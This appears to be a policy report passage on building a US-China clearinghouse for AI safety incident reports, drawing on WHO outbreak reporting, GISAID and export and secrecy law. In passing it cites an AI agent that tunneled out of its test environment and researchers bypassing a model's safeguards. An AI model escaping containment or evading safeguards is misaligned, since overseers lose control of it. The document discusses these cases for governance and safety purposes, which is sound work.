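| December 30 | Nothing yet | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia |
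| December 31 | Hears from Taiwan's disease control agency, a public alert network called ProMED, and its own Beijing office | A news site reports on one of the notices, and Wuhan publishes a bulletin on 27 cases |
| January 1–3 | Asks for information, then for verification under Article 10 | Officials brief WHO on 44 cases. A state laboratory in Wuhan decodes almost the whole genome |
| January 4–5 | Posts about the cases on Twitter, then alerts all governments | Two more state laboratories and one in Shanghai have the genome by January 5 |
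| January 11–12 | Gets a second briefing | The Shanghai scientist Zhang Yongzhen publishes the genome, and state laboratories follow a day later |
| January 13–16 | Learns of cases in Thailand and Japan and gets a fuller list of Chinese cases | Officials agree to let WHO visit Wuhan |
| January 20–23 | Sends a small team to Wuhan. Its expert advisers split on whether this is an emergency | Officials confirm that the virus spreads between people, then lock down Wuhan |
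| January 30 | Declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 other countries | |

China answered the verification request on the day WHO made it, well within the Article 10 limit. But WHO officials complained privately that China was technically meeting its obligations while withholding information they needed. WHO's representative in Beijing, Gauden Galea, said China was giving them information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster.

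The most important missing information was the genome. Scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four state laboratories identify it independently. The Associated Press instead blamed tight control of information and competition within the Chinese health system. As early as January 6, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Other countries got the genome on January 11 because Zhang published it before the authorities did.

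WHO's leaders publicly praised China's openness throughout the month, most likely to encourage it to share more information. Any intermediary that needs a member's next report will be tempted to do the same. The praise later damaged WHO's standing in Washington. In May 2020 President Trump cut ties with the organization, accusing it of colluding with China, although recordings of WHO's internal meetings show that China had told it very little. A clearinghouse could avoid some of this trouble by barring its staff from publicly praising or criticizing members.

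The panel concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and that the Regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". It thought the outbreak probably qualified as an emergency by January 22, eight days before WHO declared one, and that WHO could have advised countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until someone showed otherwise.

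The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval. The amendment to Article 10 falls well short of that, because WHO must still consider the government's views and the rule applies only if the government turns down WHO's offer of help. China mostly delayed rather than refused, so the new wording might have changed little in 2020. A lab could also withhold information from a clearinghouse without refusing, by replying promptly but saying almost nothing. The contract should therefore list what a complete report contains, such as the agent's logs and the configuration of its test environment.

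It is hard to know how much harm the delays caused. Between January 2 and January 30 the outbreak grew at least a hundredfold, according to Chinese data compiled later. But most governments did little until March, even after WHO had declared an emergency, so they might not have acted on an earlier warning either.

Governments also have reason to fear being punished for reporting an outbreak. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa within days. WHO can't solve this problem by withholding the country's name, because other countries need to know where an outbreak is. An AI safety clearinghouse could often withhold a lab's name, because engineers don't need to know which lab made a mistake to avoid repeating it.

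### Who benefits from a shared virus

Vaccine makers need virus samples as well as reports of outbreaks. Since 1952, national laboratories have sent flu samples to a WHO network that studies how the virus is changing. In the mid-2000s, scientists feared that H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, would start to spread easily between humans. Companies were developing vaccines from samples that Southeast Asian countries had supplied, but nobody had consulted those countries, and many of them could not afford the vaccines.

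Indonesia, which had the most human cases of H5N1, stopped sending its samples to WHO on December 20, 2006. This left WHO without a complete picture of how the virus was spreading and evolving. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland‐Merrett, 2017) describes the long diplomatic dispute that followed.

WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agree to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that wants the viruses signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces and reserving 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network also contribute a total of about $28 million a year. Companies sign before a pandemic, so WHO doesn't have to bargain with them during one.

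The framework covers only pandemic flu. Its contracts apply to physical samples but not to genetic sequences, which companies can now use to develop vaccines without a sample. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other diseases. Participating companies would aim to supply WHO with 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

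But the Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until WHO member states finish an annex on sharing pathogens. In May 2026 they missed their deadline and extended the talks to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if they finished sooner, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they were still aiming for May 2027 after another round of talks in November.

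The main dispute is over when companies must commit themselves. Developing countries want companies to sign a binding contract when they get access to a virus or its sequence. Rich countries' reluctance to accept this is one of the main reasons the annex is unfinished, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026). That account comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries.

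African countries have proposed a "federated model", which Cullinan (2026) describes in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would sign a data agreement with that country or region and a separate contract with WHO on sharing the benefits. One objection is that manufacturers can often get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's negotiator replied that countries will share quickly and confidently "when they can see what comes back".

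AI labs could copy the federated model by keeping their raw logs in-house and letting the clearinghouse's staff inspect them there. They would also find it easier to agree on terms than WHO's members do, because every lab would both send and receive reports. Still, a lab with more advanced agents will probably encounter new failures first, and may decide that it contributes more than it receives. The founders should settle what such a lab gets in return, perhaps the private diagnosis suggested earlier, before it has a report that the other labs badly want.

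### GISAID's bargain with scientists

Scientists may hold back the sequence of a new virus because a better-equipped competitor could analyze it and publish first. Some of the countries with H5N1 outbreaks also did not want their data released without permission, so an American database at Los Alamos kept H5N1 sequences in a section that only contributors could open. Scientists without access complained that it was a club and that they couldn't properly compare their own viruses with the ones inside. A clearinghouse that gave reports only to contributors, as Kolt and colleagues suggest for AI developers, could draw similar complaints.

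GISAID, a private database that opened in 2008, offered different terms. Anyone who gives their real identity and accepts those terms can use the data. Laboratories that supply data keep their rights to it, and users promise to credit them, try to collaborate with them and not pass the data to anyone outside GISAID.

GISAID's terms attracted data that open archives had struggled to get. In 2013 Chinese scientists immediately released the sequences from the first human cases of H7N9, another bird flu. Shu and McCauley (*GISAID*, 2017) treat this as evidence of confidence in the database, and contrast it with the slow sharing of data on Ebola and the respiratory disease MERS. Shu ran the Beijing laboratory that released the sequences, so he was well placed to explain the decision but was not a neutral judge of GISAID.

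China shared the virus itself less readily. American officials told The New York Times in 2018 that China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year, despite the 2011 framework. Chinese AI labs might likewise be willing to describe a failure long before they let anyone examine the model.

GISAID grew enormously during the Covid-19 pandemic, and complaints about how it was run increased. In Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists described unexplained interruptions of access, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters. In 2023 Science reported that researchers had lost access after criticizing GISAID. GISAID denied this but said it was working to improve its governance, according to South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

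The most serious dispute began on October 1, 2025. Nextstrain, a widely used service that tracks how viruses evolve, says GISAID told it that day that its special data feed would end immediately (Nextstrain, 2025). Two other tracking services also stopped getting regular updates that month.

GISAID defended its decisions in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), saying that an unnamed dashboard had let anonymous users download data on more than 17 million viruses. If so, GISAID was enforcing the promise that had persuaded contributors to deposit their data.

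GISAID's case against Nextstrain looks weaker. GISAID said that few people still downloaded the data packages Nextstrain made with the feed, and that Nextstrain never followed up on an offer of more limited support. It didn't accuse Nextstrain of leaking anything. Nextstrain's leaders answer in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) that the packages were only a by-product of the feed. They have continued their analyses with data from open archives.

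Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) argues that countries cannot build a shared system on a private body that can cut users off and is accountable to no one. It calls for WHO to run its own database. But it acknowledges that government-run databases suffer when foreign depositors distrust the government in charge, and that the main open archives have almost no governance.

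A clearinghouse will sometimes have to suspend a lab too, and the lab will suspect that a rival was behind the decision. GISAID's own compliance board reviewed the one appeal that GISAID has described. A clearinghouse's decision would be more convincing if the lab could appeal to outside arbitrators whom neither the clearinghouse's staff nor the lab's competitors had chosen. Except in an emergency, the clearinghouse should also give notice before a suspension, so that the lab has time to find another source for whatever it will lose.

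### When one rival leaves

President Biden reversed Trump's first attempt to leave WHO before it took effect. Trump ordered withdrawal again in January 2025, and WHO received the formal letter that week, according to *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* (Ahmad, 2025). The exit took effect a year later.

The United States had been WHO's largest donor. WHO cut its planned 2026–2027 budget by about a fifth and prepared to shed almost a quarter of its staff. China promised it $500 million over five years. Washington had complained that WHO was too close to China, but the US departure probably increased China's influence there.

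The United States also rejected the amendments to the Regulations, though Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, recalls that it had started the process that produced them. The far-left World Socialist Web Site reports in *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) that the country opposed a UN declaration on pandemics in the autumn of 2026, partly because of the dispute over sharing pathogens. The General Assembly adopted the declaration anyway, so the United States could no longer stop the others from going ahead, but it also had less reason to do what they agreed.

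Some technical contact between the United States and WHO continued after their political break. In January 2025 the US government told its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop working with WHO, yet American scientists joined WHO's flu vaccine meeting by video the next month. They can also still read WHO's public outbreak notices. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's office for the Americas but has its own membership, is another route for information. That route may close too. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports an American proposal to end PAHO funding.

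A clearinghouse that lost all its American or all its Chinese labs could no longer connect the two sides, whereas WHO can still connect more than 190 countries without the United States. Its founders could make a sudden exit less damaging by capping each country's share of the clearinghouse's budget and keeping a year's costs in reserve. If the members were companies rather than governments, one lab could also leave without taking the others with it. A government could still order all its labs out, as Washington ordered its own scientists to stop working with WHO.

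Better records might make such an order harder to justify. In 2020 WHO could not easily show Washington how hard it had pressed China, because it had complained in private meetings while praising China in public. A clearinghouse could log what its staff requested, when, and how long each answer took, and let auditors from both countries inspect the log with the labs' names removed.

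## Would American and Chinese law let labs take part?

Labs in both countries could probably join a clearinghouse that made general safety lessons public. Sharing confidential reports would be legally riskier. An American lab might need an export license to send one to a Chinese competitor, and its own copy could become evidence in a lawsuit. A Chinese lab could break secrecy or export rules whose limits are hard to know in advance, so it would probably ask its government first.

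### When a safety report counts as an export

American export rules cover goods and also "technology", which the underlying statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An engineer in California exports technology when she emails it to Shanghai. She can also export it by showing it to a Chinese colleague in California, which the rules call a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

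Whether a lab needs a license depends partly on what the report contains. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the statement that an agent tunneled out of its test environment is not technology, because it doesn't explain how to build anything. A description of the training run that produced the agent is more likely to count as technology. Even then, technology that is not on the Commerce Department's control list can usually go to an ordinary Chinese company without a license, unless the sender knows of a forbidden use, such as a military one.

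The rules don't cover published information, meaning information that is available to the public with no limits on passing it on. A report shared with a dozen members who promise confidentiality does not count as published. Posting a report on an open website is therefore legally safer than sending it privately to a few labs, although the private message may feel safer to the lab that sends it.

The exclusion also covers manuscripts that an author sends to foreign editors or reviewers intending to publish them. A clearinghouse that worked like a journal and published every report it accepted could probably rely on this. But the exclusion would not protect details meant only for the clearinghouse's staff, so a lab would have to cut them before uploading the report.

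### Why a third country doesn't help

Zhipu AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025. *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* notes that a listing covers even low-level technology. An American lab would therefore need a license to send Zhipu any unpublished technology, however harmless. The clearinghouse's staff could withhold American reports from Zhipu, but the Chinese labs could then work out which reports were American by comparing what they had received.

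Suppose Google sends some unpublished technology to a clearinghouse in Singapore, which forwards it to Zhipu. The second step is a "reexport", and it needs a license just as a direct export would, because American export rules still apply to American technology abroad. Removing Google's name would not change that, since the technology would still be American. Google could be liable as well as the clearinghouse, since Google would know that the clearinghouse forwards reports to members. A willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison.

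If a lab would need a license to send certain technology to China, it may also need one to show that technology to a Chinese reviewer on the clearinghouse's staff in Singapore.

American export rules are less of an obstacle to reports from Chinese labs, because the rules normally don't cover a Chinese lab's own technology until it enters the United States. But an American engineer's follow-up question could still count as an export if it revealed how her lab had solved the same problem.

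### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also change the rules for a single company overnight. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to screen out foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions on June 26. Four days later, it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

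The order came after another American company told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that most of the public evidence was secondhand and that one security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research. Whoever was right, labs now know that a report of a weak safeguard can take a product off the market worldwide, which gives them a strong reason not to put such a finding in writing.

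The order also complicates remote testing of a lab's model by clearinghouse staff. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software, without any transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. But the June letter treated remote access to a model as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis uncertain because a user sees only the model's answers. One of Anthropic's customers sued, and the legal question remained unsettled after the restrictions were lifted, so a cautious lab would ask for a license before foreign staff tested an advanced model.

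Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it lets an adversary do something that other available models don't, and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability, whether or not other models have it. The government has not said which reason it applies. If a sensitive capability is enough, a lab that sent a capability warning could be supplying evidence for restrictions on its own product.

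### The exception for standards bodies

One possible model is the 2020 exception that let American companies share some technology with Huawei for standards work. Before that, American engineers were unsure what they could say in standards meetings that Huawei attended. A temporary permission for work on 5G standards lasted only from May to August 2019. The guidance that replaced it left unclear whether it covered preparatory exchanges that nobody planned to publish, and some American companies held back.

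The Commerce Department later widened the exception twice:

| Year | Who could receive the information | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-sensitivity technology, for writing a standard in a standards organization |
| 2022 | Companies on the Entity List more generally | Specified items, for standards work |
| 2024 | Restricted parties and representatives of embargoed countries | Low-sensitivity technology or software, for a standard that is or will be public |

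The first row comes from *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A later Bureau rule describes the second row. The 2024 change went furthest because it removed qualifying standards work from the export rules altogether, according to Fenwick's *U.S. Government Removes Export Control Barriers for U.S. Companies*.

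The Bureau concluded that losing American leadership in standards would do much more harm than releasing some low-level technology to listed companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024). A clearinghouse asking for a similar exception would have to make a different case. Huawei may write a standard if American engineers miss the meeting, but what they lose by staying out of a clearinghouse is warnings from Chinese labs, and nobody can show in advance how useful those warnings would be.

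The exception is also too narrow to copy unchanged. It requires the work to end in a public standard, while most of a clearinghouse's reports would stay private. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported one industry group's complaint that the exception covered only items under the lightest controls and some cryptography. A clearinghouse could use it for a side project, such as writing a public standard for securing test environments, but its whole operation would be hard to describe as standards work.

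A 2021 rule on hacking tools is a better precedent in one respect, because its exemption covers information exchanged in private. The rule put new controls on technology for developing intrusion software but exempted information that people exchange to repair a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. An exemption for AI accidents could use similar wording, but that would not solve the problem with Zhipu because the 2021 rule does not override the Entity List.

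### Antitrust

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Sharing a purely technical warning is unlikely to violate it, because knowing that a grader can see a model's reasoning does not help labs fix prices. The legal risk is greater if a report reveals a launch date or if labs agree on how to respond. If a warning persuades five labs to delay a product, each may make that decision on its own, but a court could treat the delay as an illegal agreement if they decided on it together through the clearinghouse's question service.

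Labs that cooperate for safety reasons might still violate American antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The clearinghouse's staff should therefore describe hazards and possible fixes but never coordinate a pause or tell one lab what another plans to do.

Some of the protections against re-identification would help here too. American agencies used to promise hospitals that they would not normally challenge a price survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five hospitals contributed to each figure. They withdrew that promise in 2023, so meeting those conditions no longer provides the same assurance. The founders could instead describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states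 whether the department currently intends to sue.

### Reports as evidence

American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents in its possession. Even if the clearinghouse deleted a lab's name from a report after sixty days, the lab would still have its own copy, which it would have to keep once it expected a lawsuit. A lab that sent the clearinghouse its lawyers' analysis of an accident could also lose the legal privilege protecting it.

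Labs had reason to worry in 2026 that regulators could subpoena their reports to a clearinghouse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A request for documents on safety incidents would probably cover a report to a clearinghouse, and a promise of confidentiality between private parties would not defeat a valid subpoena.

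On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In a case like this, a private report admitting that a safeguard had failed would help the plaintiffs, especially if the company had publicly praised the same safeguard that month.

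Receiving reports also carries a risk, because a lab that ignored a warning and then had the same accident could no longer say it had not known of the danger.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes both sides of a related dispute over how a federal incident database would affect companies' legal risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said reporting could open companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit that proposed the database, said it would lower their risk because a company that learned from reported incidents could show it had acted reasonably. Both may be right, because receiving warnings would help the legal defense of a lab that promptly acted on them and hurt that of a lab that ignored them.

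### The 2015 information-sharing law

The nearest existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal safeguards, including liability protection and an antitrust exemption, when they share data about cyber threats with one another or with the federal government. The law will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. A House bill introduced on December 8 would extend it again as part of a measure that funds the government until March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The law has lapsed several times in the past two years.

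Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Trump administration has also asked for a renewal of several years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul will soon lose the chair of the committee responsible, which may make a longer renewal easier.

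Even if the law were made permanent, it would cover only part of what a clearinghouse does. It protects information about attacks, vulnerabilities and defenses, so a report of a jailbreak might qualify, but a report of a training mistake like Google's would not. It also excludes exchanges with foreign powers, which can include organizations that a foreign government directs and controls, and so might include a state-backed Chinese lab. The law also doesn't exempt anyone from export controls.

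### What Chinese law restricts

A Chinese lab would have to consider rules on data, secrets and technology exports, each with its own regulator.

China's data rules are the easiest to satisfy. They restrict the export of personal information and of "important data", which is information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Since 2024, a company has had to seek a security assessment for data as "important" only if officials have told it, or announced publicly, that the data belong in that category. A short account of a failed training run should usually pass, but an agent's raw logs might not, because they can contain users' conversations. More rules are arriving, however. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists cross-border data transfers among the subjects of China's recent measures.

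Another provision bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A Chinese lab would therefore want to know what would happen if an American court demanded its report from the clearinghouse. Immunity in the host country could reduce that risk.

China's secrecy law is more dangerous because its limits are vague. State secrets can include scientific and technical matters. The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, also covers unclassified documents and data related to "national security and interests". Illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases can bring a life sentence, or the death penalty if the harm is particularly grave.

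Chinese authorities have investigated intermediaries under these laws. In 2023 security officers searched offices of Capvision, a consulting firm that arranged paid conversations between Chinese experts and clients, some of them foreign. State television accused it of helping sensitive information reach foreigners. A clearinghouse would not pay its sources, but its work would look similar because it would collect technical knowledge from people in China and pass it to foreigners.

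Export rules are also becoming stricter. On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology for models trained on the country's key sensitive data and for agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defense or core government work. Companies could export technologies on the separate restricted list if they complied with the rules.

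The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and foreigners could still use controlled models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American law also exempts published technology. The draft's exemption would help Chinese labs that release their models openly. If DeepSeek discussed a flaw in a model that anyone can download, it would not be exporting the model, but the draft might still cover an unpublished explanation of the training mistake behind the flaw.

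Exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the draft appeared. Registration can be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state media-affiliated account's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed theirs for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. But these are well-known companies seeking a commercial license to sell abroad, which the government wants to encourage. It might be less receptive to an engineer admitting a problem to a foreign body.

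AsiaOne also cites a July report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If officials impose these restrictions, clearinghouse staff may be unable to test those models. One of the draft's stated aims is to prevent misuse, such as the use of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. A Chinese lab could argue that warnings about such systems serve the same aim, but the commerce ministry would have to agree.

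Chinese courts may also treat a warning as evidence. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone does not make a provider liable. According to the official commentary, developers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. A lab that ignored a warning about its agents would find it harder to show that it had met that duty.

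### The risk to employees

Engineers who deal with a clearinghouse may risk their jobs even if their company approves of it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

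The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public evidence does not show which side is right.

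METR is American and was already working with the company, so messages to a foreign body with Chinese members would look more suspicious than messages to METR. Each lab should therefore name the employees who may send reports and state in writing what the reports may include. The clearinghouse could refuse official reports from anyone else. These rules would protect employees from misunderstandings but would not help an engineer whose managers wanted to hide an accident.

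An engineer who reported without permission would take the greatest risk. In the United States, she could face a trade-secret claim, and export-control law would treat her as the exporter of any controlled technology in the report. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities or to appropriate people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a foreign clearinghouse. In China, she could be punished under the counter-espionage law. The clearinghouse should warn would-be informants of these risks before they upload anything, and direct Americans to the protected channels.

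### Which messages are riskiest

| Message | Main risk in American law | Main risk in Chinese law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lesson, published to everyone | A plaintiff identifies the lab | Secrecy rules apply before publication | Low |
| Near miss or training failure, for members only | License needed for Zhipu, and sometimes for others | Officials treat the details as restricted technology | Medium |
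| Incident that harmed outsiders | Lawsuits and investigations | Personal data in the report, and liability for fault | High |
| Capability warning | New export controls on the model | Officials treat the capability as secret | High |
| Unrepaired flaw in someone else's software | Export controls on hacking techniques | The vulnerability rule bars giving unpublished details to the clearinghouse | High |
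| Raw logs, working jailbreaks or access to a model | License may be needed even for unlisted companies | Data, secrecy and export rules may all apply | Highest |

These ratings are rough, and a lawyer would want to see the actual report. A report on a near miss can be risky to share if it describes a valuable training method. An incident that harmed outsiders may carry little export risk, because the lesson can be as simple as disconnecting a test environment from the internet.

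### How to lower the risk

Publishing to everyone is the only remedy labs could adopt without new permission from Washington. It would work well for general lessons and would let Zhipu take part as a reader. But it can't protect the confidential exchanges that are the main reason for a clearinghouse.

For reports that need a license, American labs could ask the Commerce Department for a general authorization instead of a separate license for each one. The June 26 letter to Anthropic shows that the department can write one quickly. That letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, lifted the license requirement for named organizations and their foreign employees. A similar letter could name the clearinghouse, its staff and its members, and list the kinds of report they may exchange. The department could also add an exception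 to Zhipu's Entity List entry, as it did in 2020 when it rewrote 93 entries for Huawei and its affiliates. A published rule would be safer than a letter, because the department can withdraw a letter by sending another.

A safe harbor from lawsuits would need an act of Congress. The best model may be the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals send analyses of medical errors to safety organizations, and the law generally keeps those analyses out of court. It does not protect the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still sue and use it as evidence. An AI version could protect a lab's report to the clearinghouse while leaving the agent's logs available to courts. Congress should also decide whether plaintiffs may use the warnings a lab received as evidence against it. Full protection would encourage labs to join but also shield a lab that ignored clear warnings,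 so Congress might protect only labs that reviewed each warning within a set time.

China could write a matching protection into its planned AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. For now, a Chinese lab could hope for no more than written approval from the relevant ministries. Several ministries would have to sign, because approval from the commerce ministry would not bind the state security ministry.

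Both governments should approve categories of messages in advance instead of reading each report. Reading every report would take weeks and let officials block embarrassing ones. It would also give each government a record of its own labs' failures, with the labs named.

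## Should the host be Singapore, Switzerland or an international organization?

Singapore looks like the best place to start, because labs from both countries already work there and its government has people who test AI models. Switzerland has clearer law on immunity, so a second office in Geneva could hold the most sensitive records. No existing international organization fits well. Most don't have both the United States and China as members, and UN bodies move slowly and would seem to US officials like a step toward global regulation.

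### What a host has to provide

The founders could judge each candidate by five questions:

- Would Washington and Beijing both let their labs send reports there?
- Would the law protect the files and the staff?
- Could the host supply people who are able to check technical reports?
- How soon could the clearinghouse open, and how fast could it then make decisions?
- Would both sides stay if relations got worse?

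Acceptance by both capitals matters most, because the clearinghouse exists to connect the two sides.

Legal protection usually comes from a headquarters agreement, a treaty or contract in which the host state grants an organization immunity and protects its premises and files. Police then can't search the office without permission, local courts can't order the staff to hand over a report, and nobody can sue the staff for doing their jobs. But the agreement binds only the host. An American court could still order Google to produce its own copy of a report, and the Chinese police could still question a Chinese analyst when she went home.

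Governments normally grant this immunity to bodies that other governments have set up or joined, so a club of companies would struggle to get it. But governments that join can also leave. An anti-piracy center in Singapore got immunity as a body with member governments, and it has also had a member leave.

### Singapore

The ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre has collected reports of piracy and armed robbery at sea since 2006. Parts of its founding treaty, the *Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships* (2004, reproduced by the Centre for International Law), resemble a draft charter for a clearinghouse. Each member country names a contact point, which must promptly report attacks and imminent threats. The center analyzes the reports, warns members of danger and prepares unclassified versions for shipping companies. It may not release anything a country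 sends without that country's advance consent. The treaty grants the center and its staff the immunities they need in Singapore, and a headquarters agreement specifies the details.

China and the United States have both accepted a confidential reporting center in Singapore, through the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy. China was a founding member, and the United States had joined by the time *Singapore to Host the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy* (Singapore Ministry of Transport, 2022) announced a new headquarters agreement. The headquarters agreement lasts only five years, until March 31, 2027. A clearinghouse should ask for a longer term, so that the host has fewer chances to use renewal to bargain for access or influence.

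A clearinghouse would have a harder job than the piracy center in one respect, because it would handle failures by its own member companies, while the piracy center handles attacks by outsiders. The piracy center's governing council also decides everything by consensus, which gives each member a veto. That would be reasonable for changing a clearinghouse's basic rules but not for releasing individual reports.

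On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave ReCAAP, despite its capable host and useful task. ReCAAP was one of 66 organizations listed in the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), which gives no reason specific to piracy or Singapore. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the listed bodies in general as "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", according to The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*.

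Singapore has also brought the two countries' AI researchers together. On April 26, 2025, it hosted more than 100 people at a meeting on AI safety research. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives and that participants came from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

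The result was the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. It came two months after a Paris summit where countries disagreed publicly about AI. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who worked on the document, told Euronews that the summit had left the false impression "that people don't agree about AI safety".

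A second meeting in May 2026 drew contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Andrew Yao of the China AI Safety and Development Association. A clearinghouse would need the trust of both organizations. But the meetings produced a list of research priorities, and agreeing on those is much easier than telling a competitor about a recent failure.

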